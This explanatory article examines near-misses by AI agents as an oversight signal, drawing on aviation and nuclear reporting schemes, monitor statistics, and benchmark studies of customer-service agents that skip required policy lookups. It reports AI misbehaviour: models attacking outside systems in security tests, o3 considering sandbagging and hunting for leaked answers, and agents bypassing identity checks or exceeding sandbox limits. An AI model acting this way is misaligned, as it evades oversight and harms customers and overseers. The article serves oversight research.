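# Near-misses by AI agents as a warning signal for oversight

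## What counts as a near-miss by an AI agent

A near-miss by an AI agent is an episode in which the agent moves towards doing something its overseers have forbidden but does not do it. The term comes from workplace safety, where employers record events that could have injured someone but didn't, so that they can fix the cause before anyone is hurt. Overseers of AI agents now hope to do the same. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had attacked real outside systems during security tests. On 4 August, an alliance of technology companies proposed a confidential channel for reporting such incidents, including near-misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

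An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or an email account. When the model writes text that contains a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before writing again. A run may take a handful of these rounds or thousands, and its stored record is called a trace. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into inputs (instructions, constraints, available tools), execution (reasoning, tool calls, results) and outputs. The inputs matter as much as the actions because nobody can tell whether a step broke a rule without knowing which rules the agent was given.

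The trace includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's intent often shows there before it shows in any outside action. The chain of thought is an imperfect guide, since the reasoning a model writes can leave out what drove its answer.

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. People cannot interpret them by looking, but researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from them. They collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, such as runs that did and did not end in a data leak, and fit the classifier to separate the two. The probe can then score new runs. A monitor is any system that examines traces or activations and raises alerts. It can be a probe, a second language model that reads the trace,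 or a list of forbidden commands. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes a monitor that tracks an agent as it works and either halts it or calls in a human.

### Why a near-miss needs a line

*Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines a near miss as an event that does no harm but "has the potential to cause injury or ill health". A common version adds that a slight shift in time or position would have caused harm. A brick that lands a metre from a worker fits both definitions. It is easy to classify because everyone agrees that a crushed skull is harm, and anyone can see how far away the brick fell.

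An AI agent that sends a customer file to an outside address is doing something routine at one company and committing a serious breach at another. There is also no physical distance to measure between drafting the email and sending it. Somebody therefore has to state in advance which actions or outcomes count as violations, and an episode is a near-miss only in relation to that definition.

The workplace definition needs a second repair. 

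OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, describes a near miss in its manual for field staff as an unintentional "close call or narrow escape." An AI agent that tries to export a file has usually produced a plan to do so. The plan may rest on a mistake, but the attempt is not an accident in the way that dropping a brick is. A definition limited to unintentional events would therefore exclude most of what overseers want to see.

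Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Some definitions in their review included near misses, some excluded them, and one also counted events in which AI had brought a benefit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word narrowly, only for events that directly or indirectly cause harm. Wei and Heim propose four levels. A hazard is a condition of the system, a situation is that hazard once exposed to the outside world, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm, and a harm event is one that did. These levels are useful here if "caused harm" is replaced with "crossed the line".

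### Four kinds of near-miss

Suppose an electricity supplier runs an agent that answers customers' emails and edits their records. The supplier's rules are that customer data must not leave the company's network and that bank details may change only at the account holder's request. To help prevent violations of the second rule, the supplier requires the agent to look up the result of an identity check before it edits any bank details.

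A contractor emails to ask for a list of customers. The agent attaches 4,000 records to a reply and sends it, but the company's mail server rejects the attachment. This is a blocked attempt, meaning that the agent tried to cross a line and something outside the agent stopped it. If a filter against data leaks stopped the email, a safeguard worked, but if the attachment was merely too big, the company got lucky and has no working safeguard.

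*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes two lucky near-misses from tests of airline customer-service agents, whose tool calls had to be approved by a second model, the verifier. In one, the agent claimed that a gift card would cover a fare difference. In the other, it claimed that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The verifier accepted both claims and approved the calls. The booking system's ordinary checks then rejected them, because the card balance was too low and the flight did not exist on that date. Nothing in the database changed, so both tasks scored as passes in all four trials, even though the verifier had failed to catch the bad calls.

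In an abandoned attempt, the agent starts to do something forbidden and stops by itself. For example, the supplier's agent attaches the 4,000 records to a draft, writes in its reasoning that customer data may not leave the network, and deletes the draft. Such episodes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary deliberation. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. Whether that is an abandoned attempt depends on how far the reasoning went. A workable rule is to require that the agent adopted the forbidden plan, in words or by a first step, before dropping it. Under this rule, a model that lists an option only to reject it has not made an attempt.

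When an agent skips a required check but gets the right result, its work looks good. Suppose a customer asks the agent to change her bank details, and the agent does so without looking up the identity check. She really is the account holder, so the new details are correct, but the agent would presumably have done the same for an impostor who wrote the same email. *PolicyGuide* (2026), following earlier work by Rabinovich and colleagues, uses "near miss" for a case in which the agent changes data without first making a check that the policy requires, but the task still ends correctly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an agent told to use a calculator tool for sums correctly wrote out $248 + $259 = $507 without it.

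The last kind of near-miss, the internal approach, leaves no outward sign. The agent politely declines the contractor's request, and its chain of thought contains nothing odd, but a probe gives its activations a high score because they resemble those from earlier runs that ended in a leak. A reviewer can see the rejected email in the trace of a blocked attempt, but nothing in the trace of an internal approach can confirm or refute the score, so the evidence is only as reliable as the probe.

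### What falls outside

A correct refusal is not by itself a near-miss. If a contractor asks an agent for records that it must not share and the agent says no, the agent has taken no step towards sharing them. A count of refusals measures how often people ask for forbidden things. A refusal is worth examining only if something else in the run, such as a deleted draft or a probe's score, suggests that the agent came close to complying.

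Exposure to a hazard alone is not a near-miss either. HSE uses a separate term, "undesired circumstance", for conditions that could cause harm but have not yet led to an event, and gives the example of untrained nurses handling heavy patients. The equivalent for the supplier would be an agent that holds a password with export rights and never uses it.

*MasDrift* (2026) does not observe this distinction. It examined teams of agents that hand a task from one to another, and it counts a run as a near miss if a limit on what the agents were allowed to do got lost along the way but no unauthorized action followed. The paper calculates the near-miss rate as a range, from the total share of runs that lost the limit and the total share with an unauthorized action. If 40% lost the limit and 1.5% contained an unauthorized action, the near-miss rate is between 38.5% and 40%, depending on how far the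 two groups overlap. For a model configuration labelled Sol, the rate was at least 33.5% under every arrangement of the agents, while the share of runs with an unauthorized action never exceeded 1.5%. Across forty combinations of model and arrangement, the two measures were mildly anticorrelated (r = −0.26), so setups that lost the limit more often did not tend to produce more unauthorized actions.

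These runs belong in the same category as the untrained nurses. The agent at the end of the chain did not know about the limit and did not break it. The runs should be recorded separately, because the remedy is to fix the handover between agents. Counting them as near-misses would put a third or more of Sol's runs in the log and make it harder to find the cases in which an agent tried to do something forbidden.

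A small violation can also be recorded as only a near-miss of a larger one. Suppose the supplier forbids its agent to open the records of customers it is not serving, and the agent opens a neighbour's record, reads it and stops. Someone might log this as a near-miss of a data leak, and it may be one. But the agent has also broken the access rule, and a log entry that mentions only the leak would omit that violation.

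### A failed connection

The dependence on the line is plainest in a case that comes up often. An agent has instructions to stay inside a closed test environment. It tries to connect to an outside server, and a firewall drops the request. If the rule-maker drew the line at access, this is a blocked attempt. If the rule-maker drew it at trying, the violation was complete as soon as the agent sent the request. Moving the line changes the label on neighbouring cases too:

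| What the agent does | Line at sending data out | Line at access | Line at trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the connection command, then deletes it unsent | Abandoned attempt | Abandoned attempt | Abandoned attempt |
| Sends the request in order to upload a file; the firewall drops it | Blocked attempt | Blocked attempt | Violation |
| Connects in order to upload a file, then closes the connection unused | Abandoned attempt | Violation | Violation |
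| Connects and uploads the file | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The same ambiguity affects unchecked successes. If the supplier treats skipping an identity check as a violation, the agent that skipped it broke a rule even though it changed the right customer's bank details. The ambiguity also affects a case that Kirgis and colleagues list, in which o3 searched for a leaked solution to its task and failed to find one. The search is a near-miss if the rule forbids only using leaked answers, but a violation if the rule forbids looking for them.

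The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, would have members report any AI system that accesses a third party's system without authorization. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), it would also cover a system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. Failed attempts at access could therefore be reportable, but only if they continue after that suspicion arises. The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so unauthorized access would still count if the agent mistook a real server for a simulated one. "Certain near misses" are reportable as well, but the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced the draft, doesn't define the term.

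Two companies with identical agents could therefore report very different numbers of near-misses. They can address this by logging what the agent tried, what stopped it, and which rule applied at the time. Anyone who defines near-misses differently can then recount them.

### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors give each run a score and trigger an alert when the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

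AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two true cases score 90 and 60, and three harmless ones score 70, 40 and 20, the true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Willful Disobedience* reports that AgentPex, a trace-checking tool, had an AUC of 0.680 at picking out runs that had failed their task. This means the failed run would get the worse score in about 68 of 100 random pairs of one failed and one successful run, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

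Lead time is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an alert and when the agent crosses the line. An alert at step 12 of a run that crosses at step 15 has a lead time of three steps, which may be enough for an automatic stop but is unlikely to be enough for a person to intervene. Because a near-miss has no crossing, researchers have to measure lead time on runs that did cross, or use resampling to estimate what would have followed, restarting the model many times from one point in a stored trace.

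### Why most alerts are false

The number of real alerts also depends on how rare the true cases are, so none of these measures is enough to predict it. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 contain a true approach to the line, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 95 of the 100 true cases and 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless runs, which is 99,999 false alerts. Of the 100,094 alerts in total, 95 are real, which is under 0.1%, or about one in 1,050.

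In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a true approach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising the detection rate in the example from 95% to 100% adds only five true alerts. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless run in 105,000.

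Uber's monitoring system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, SiliconANGLE reports, and at that pace a company reaches 10 million runs in 50 days. At the rates assumed above, its reviewers would face about 2,000 alerts a day, of which about two would be real. At five minutes per alert, that is full-time work for around 20 people, nearly all of it on false alarms. Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. This team risks both, since people who see almost nothing but false alarms tend to dismiss the real ones too.

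It also matters whether the 1% false positive rate applies to each step or to each run. If it applies to each step and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alert.

Kirgis and colleagues are less concerned about false alarms. They advise analysts looking for rare and dangerous actions to worry mainly about missing cases, because a person can easily check the few that turn up. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. The advice suits that example because the log shows whether the deletion happened and the analyst has only a benchmark's worth of runs to search. It works poorly for millions of runs and for events as hard to confirm as an internal approach.

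Reviewers can reduce their workload by sorting the alerts by score and reading only the top thousand, which works if the true cases are among the highest-scoring. AUC is a poor guide to whether they are, because it averages over the whole range of scores. A monitor with an AUC of 0.99 may still rank 10,000 harmless runs above the first true case.

A second stage of review helps more predictably. Suppose a slower and more expensive monitor rereads only the 100,094 flagged runs, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps about 85 of the 95 true cases, missing the other ten, and about 1,000 of the false ones. Nearly 8% of the remaining alerts are real, and over 50 days the reviewers see about 22 a day instead of 2,000. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both are language models reading the same trace, they will often wrongly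 flag the same runs, and the second will keep far more than 1% of the false alarms.

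## How aviation and nuclear power use near-misses

American agencies have collected near-misses in aviation and nuclear power for more than 40 years, and they have long had to pick out a few serious cases from many harmless ones. The aviation scheme relies on people to report what went wrong, while the nuclear regulator calculates how close each event came to disaster.

### Aviation: asking the people involved

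On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and everyone aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early to 1,800 feet. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to provide such a system.

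Anyone can file a report with NASA. It received 9,881 in April 2026, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Private pilots and flight attendants sent roughly 1,500 each, and most of the rest came from military personnel, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it counted 8,846 in February. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

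The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who has just flown too low has good reason not to report it to the FAA. The FAA launched a reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA, which has no enforcement role, receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA could keep people anonymous, which would lead more of them to report.

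Each NASA report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear something up. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. But it leaves the names on reports that contain evidence of a crime, which it passes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on accounts of accidents, which it passes to the FAA and the accident investigators.

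The receipt can spare its holder a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

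Because of the first condition, a pilot who knowingly skipped a check and landed safely gets no immunity and has much less reason to report it. Such a landing is the aviation counterpart of the unchecked success, and ASRS is presumably weakest at capturing these cases.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and, if they see a hazard, send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order a fix. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to repaint, enlarge and move a painted X. ASRS has issued about 8,150 alerts in 50 years, or one for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database, a newsletter and research. They also helped shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of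 flight.

NASA does not verify the reports, and their number does not measure safety. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop does not show that flying became safer. A single good report can still reveal a misleading navigation chart, even if many other pilots noticed the problem and did not report it.

### Nuclear power: calculating how close it was

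The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power plants to report certain events, so it does not depend on voluntary reports. In 1978 a review group urged it to analyse precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes this history and the programme's method.

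The programme is concerned with one outcome, damage to the reactor's core. When something has upset the plant, such as a power cut, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

score = P(core damage | the event that occurred and the equipment that had already failed).

Nuclear analysts use a computer model of the plant where the near-miss happened. The model contains the sequences of failures that end in core damage and a probability for each failure. The analysts set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, leave the others unchanged, and add up the probabilities of the sequences to estimate how likely the near-miss was to end in core damage.

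Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power, and the core will overheat unless at least one of two backup generators works. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the other, so the score is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If one generator was already out for repair when the storm arrived, the score is 0.02, fifty times higher. The plant may come through unharmed in both cases, and each would add one to a simple count of near-misses.

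Sometimes a plant discovers that a piece of equipment has been broken for months, although nothing happened in that time that required it. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken generator raises the annual probability from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 and goes unnoticed for three months, the increase over that period is a quarter of the annual difference, or 1 in 100,000.

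NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a precursor as an event with at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of core damage. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one. The basic threshold is higher for upsets at some plants, so that uncomplicated shutdowns don't qualify. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes 165 event reports in 2024, of which the initial screening removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a failed generator, for which the plant had issued no event report.

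### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa with winds that may have reached 130 miles per hour. It damaged all six of the outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. For about 25 hours the plant's safety systems ran on two diesel generators. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of them, so operators routed the water around the strainer. Both generators kept running, and inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

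*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) estimated the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250, just below the threshold for a significant precursor. The calculation treated the loss of power, the clogged strainer, and the outage of a fire pump for maintenance as certain. It gave the generators their usual probability of failing, even though both had worked. About 35% of the total came from a single sequence, in which both generators and both high-pressure systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

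The figure is a rough estimate, with Hunter's 90% range running from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, a factor of 20. Without portable backup equipment, the score would have been about ten times higher, and the data on how often that equipment fails were only preliminary. The score is still precise enough to distinguish the storm from a one-in-a-million event.

The storm did not involve a violation of any enforceable rule, so regulators who looked only for violations would have learned little from it. The NRC (2021) modelled similar storms at eight sample plants and found that the added risk was too small to justify immediate orders. It imposed no new requirements but told every plant operator which features reduce the danger, such as a way to bypass a clogged strainer or a generator that does not need the same cooling water.

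### Do fewer minor events mean fewer disasters?

Many safety programmes assume that near-misses predict serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a study of more than 75,000 accident reports. For every major injury he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. He concluded that a company that reduced its minor accidents would also have fewer major ones. Safety managers have drawn his ratio as a triangle ever since.

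Frank Bird produced a new version of the accident triangle in 1966 from 1.7 million reports. The usual account gives one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 near-misses. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* instead labels the lower layers as 30 near-misses and 600 unsafe acts. The two accounts therefore differ by a factor of 20 in the number of near-misses per serious injury.

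No fixed ratio has held up across industries. British figures for the mid-1990s show 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death, while a 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because his files are lost.

Even if the ratio of minor to fatal accidents were stable, preventing minor accidents might not prevent deaths, because the two can have different causes. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* reports that transport played a part in 40.3% of deaths but only 4.6% of injuries that caused no disability. If employers prevented all of those injuries that did not involve transport, the injury count would fall by about 95%, but a hazard involved in two in five deaths would remain. Anderson and Denkl (2010) argued that something similar had happened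 in the oil and gas industry, where minor accidents fell considerably but deaths stopped falling. They blamed the triangle for drawing supervisors' attention to common, small risks.

*Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*, however, cites statistical work by Marshall and colleagues in support of Heinrich's theory for occupational accidents. The theory's critics and defenders can both be right if it holds only where small and large accidents happen in the same way. A brick that lands beside a worker falls for the same reasons as one that hits him, but we can learn little about a truck's brakes from a cut finger. Likewise, if a company's agents skip fewer identity checks, that does not show they are less likely to attack an outside server.

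The NRC's records also show that a raw count of precursors can be a poor measure of risk. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, and on average each of those two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the others. If the industry had prevented half of the other 72, the number of precursors would have fallen by almost half, but the total risk would have fallen by less than a fifth.

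### When a near-miss reassures people

Even a well-chosen near-miss is useful only if people take it as a warning, and they often take it as reassurance instead. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. All of them were given the same odds of damage, but those who knew that earlier drives had ended safely by luck were more willing to take the risk.

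The way a near-miss is described can change how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and found that people took fewer precautions after learning that earlier storms had done no harm. They took more if the account made clear how easily harm could have followed. An overseer of AI agents could log the rejected email from the electricity supplier as "attachment rejected, no data lost", which is reassuring, or as "the agent sent 4,000 customer records and only a size limit stopped them", which shows how close it came to causing harm. The NRC's scoring takes the second approach, because it gives no credit for a generator that happened to work.

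Whole organisations can come to find near-misses reassuring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttles came back, and engineers and managers came to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, and all seven crew members died.

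In February 2002, FirstEnergy found leaking nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and then serious damage to the steel around them. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage from the plant's combined faults at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. As of July 2024, no later event had reached the NRC's "significant" threshold. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the containment air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning was needed. FirstEnergy attributed the discolouration they found to corrosion in the coolers themselves. It later acknowledged that staff had noticed each problem but that "no collective significance was recognised".

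The staff had partly misdiagnosed what they saw, so this is not a pure case of normalised deviance. FirstEnergy also doubted that the signs would have led anyone to the damage in time. Either way, a log that recorded each cleaning as a separate, closed item would not have helped.

### What is different about agents

The Aviation Safety Reporting System needs confidentiality and immunity because the only record of many near-misses is in a pilot's memory. An agent's software stores a trace of what the agent did whether or not anyone wants to report it, including the skipped checks that a person would keep quiet about. Companies may still refuse to share their traces, and somebody has to find the important ones among millions.

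The NRC has to use a model of the plant to estimate what might have happened at Duane Arnold, because it cannot repeat the storm. An overseer of AI agents can resample instead, running an agent many times from the same situation and counting how often the run ends in a violation.

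## Skipped checks behind correct results in customer-service agents

Ordinary tests of AI agents cover only the result, so they miss cases where an agent skipped a check but still got the result right. Researchers often test customer-service agents on τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent looks up and changes records on the customer's behalf. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state. If an agent cancels a booking that qualified for cancellation, the database matches that state whether or not the agent looked at the booking first.

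The benchmark's tools don't catch the omission either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some of them will carry out any well-formed change, even one the company's policy forbids. The policy is only a document in the agent's instructions, so compliance depends on the model.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding skipped checks in the traces of runs that ended correctly. In 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed data, depending on the model, the agent skipped a lookup that the policy required but still reached the correct result.

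### From a written rule to a search of the trace

The method builds on ToolGuard, which Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues designed to prevent policy violations (*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, 2025). Before the agent goes into service, a language model reads the policy, matches each rule to the tool it restricts, and writes a short Python function, or guard, to check that the rule is followed. During a run, ToolGuard executes the guard before each change. If the change would break a rule, ToolGuard blocks it and tells the agent to revise its plan. Langflow offers ToolGuard as a beta component to developers who build their own agents (*Policies (Beta)*).

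Rabinovich and colleagues run the guards after the conversation ends, for a different purpose. A guard has to fetch data to test its rule, and each fetch reveals a fact the agent also needed.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation 123 and says she booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent takes her word for it and cancels. The analysis then goes as follows:

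1. The software finds the call that changed data, which is the cancellation of reservation 123.
2. It loads the guard for the cancellation tool and runs it on the same reservation number.
3. The guard's 24-hour test asks for the reservation details, because it needs the booking time.
4. The software searches the earlier part of the trace for that lookup, or for another that returned the same fact, such as a list of all the customer's reservations.
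5. It finds neither. If the final database is correct, the run counts as a near-miss.

In general, a change is adequately informed if each lookup in its guards, or an equivalent lookup, appears earlier in the trace. The customer's statements don't count as evidence.

The benchmark also contains a dishonest version of this request. *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page from SASY, a company that sells policy-enforcement software, describes a task in which the user claims to have booked that morning but the record shows that the booking is 13 days old. An agent that trusts this customer breaks the rule, as the electricity supplier's agent would if it trusted an impostor.

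Customers who volunteer information can also make agents more likely to skip a check. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that must work out a membership discount. When the customer gave an ID number and added "I am a Gold member", nearly all the agents skipped the membership lookup.

### How often agents skipped a lookup

A correct result reached with skipped checks is only meaningful if the benchmark scores results correctly. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore used a corrected version, τ²-verified, which they credit to *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They ran six models on its 50 tasks, four times each.

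| Model | Runs with a change to data | Near-misses, as a share of those runs | Policy violations, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

The ranking of the models is uncertain because the gap between GPT5-chat and GPT-oss-120b rests on about 17 runs against eight, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Qwen's low near-miss rate is also misleading because the 144 runs in its denominator must include many failures. Qwen failed 61% of its runs, which leaves about 78 correct ones, and its dozen or so near-misses make up at least 15% of those.

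Agents most often skipped a lookup when they moved a customer to another flight. The policy requires the new flight to have the status "available", but agents often didn't check. Rabinovich and colleagues had added the flight-status tool themselves to make sure agents could check the status, so the original benchmark might have produced a different pattern. Agents also charged or refunded the payment method on the old reservation without checking that it was still valid.

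GPT5-chat had the highest near-miss rate and the lowest violation rate, and Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two rates across the six models. *MANTRA* (2026) hints that there may be one, because Qwen3.6:36B never changed data prematurely on the airline and retail tasks and also performed best on them. Neither result is enough to justify using a model's near-miss rate to predict its violations.

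Violations also outnumbered near-misses for every model, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. GPT5-chat broke the policy in 12% of all its runs and had a near-miss in 8.5%. The mix of tasks probably explains much of this. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, by *PolicyGuard*'s count, the correct response is to refuse, so skipping a check often leads to a violation. Most real customers presumably tell the truth about when they booked, so a real airline could have far more unchecked successes per violation than the benchmark.

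### Counting calls instead of runs

*PolicyGuide* (August 2026) applied the idea to three versions of an agent based on GPT 5.4. The first had no guard. In the second, the PolicyGuard verifier mentioned earlier reviewed each proposed change. In the third, PolicyGuide tracked the conversation on a flowchart of the policy and told the agent which step came next. The table gives the share of changes made without a required lookup in runs that ended correctly.

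| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 0% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 0% |

Rabinovich and colleagues divide the number of near-miss runs by the number of all runs with a change, including failed runs. *PolicyGuide* divides the number of uninformed changes by the number of all changes in correct runs. Because the two rates are calculated differently, they don't show that agents got worse between March and August.

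Suppose an agent changes data in 100 runs. Sixty of these end correctly, with two changes each, and in 12 of those 60 the agent made one of the two changes without a lookup. The first method divides 12 by all 100 runs, which gives 12%. The second divides 12 by the 120 changes in correct runs, which gives 10%. Dividing by the 60 correct runs gives 20%. The two studies also used different models and different versions of the benchmark, so their figures can be compared only within each study.

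### Why guarding each change didn't help

PolicyGuard barely changed the rate in retail, and the rate rose in airline. The increase is weak evidence because the plain agent and the guarded one each completed only about 45 of the airline runs that required a change. If those runs averaged about 1.4 changes each, as the retail runs did, the gap is roughly five calls.

The direction of the effect even depends on which calls one counts. *PolicyGuard*, by the same three researchers, also includes changes in failed runs, and by that count the guard lowered GPT 5.4's airline rate from 33.8% to 29.1%. The two papers report identical scores for each of the four trials, so the runs are evidently the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both agent and verifier, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, it fell from 18.5% to 15.9%. These results suggest that reviewing each change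 sometimes reduces unchecked successes, but not reliably.

*PolicyGuide* argues that a guard of this kind acts too late. It runs only when the agent proposes a change, and by then the agent may already have given an instruction out of order, which no later check can undo. This is a serious problem in telecom, where 27 of the policy's 50 requirements depend on order, but only two of 43 do in airline and one of 28 in retail. An agent that has failed to look up a booking can still do so just before cancelling it, when PolicyGuard has access to the whole conversation.

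In those two domains, the more likely explanations are errors of judgement and disagreement about what the policy requires. PolicyGuard works from the policy text and a machine-written checklist, while the near-miss count uses ToolGuard's machine-written guards. If a guard requires a lookup that the verifier treats as unnecessary, a change approved without that lookup will count as a near-miss. A high rate can therefore mean that the verifier overlooked necessary checks or that the guard was too strict.

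Another weakness of the near-miss rate is that it leaves out checks made by ToolGuard itself. *PolicyGuard* reports that ToolGuard raised the rate for all three models, including from 14.7% to 35.5% for Sonnet 4.6. But ToolGuard's guards perform their own lookups, an estimated seven to ten in each run that requires a change, and these never appear in the trace. Because ToolGuard checked bookings that the agent did not, the company had more protection than the near-miss rate indicates. However, ToolGuard also blocked so many legitimate changes that the share of tasks Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four trials fell from 72% to 58%.

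PolicyGuide had the lowest rate in both airline and retail. For example, when an agent tried to book a flight immediately, PolicyGuide prompted it to ask for the customer's ID, then load the profile, and then continue step by step through the search, the payment and the customer's confirmation. The guidance cost about $0.40 per airline conversation and made each one take almost six times as long. It is also only advisory, because PolicyGuide intercepts an unauthorized change but lets an immediate second attempt through. In a stress test, all 13 forced retries succeeded.

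### Can the measure be trusted?

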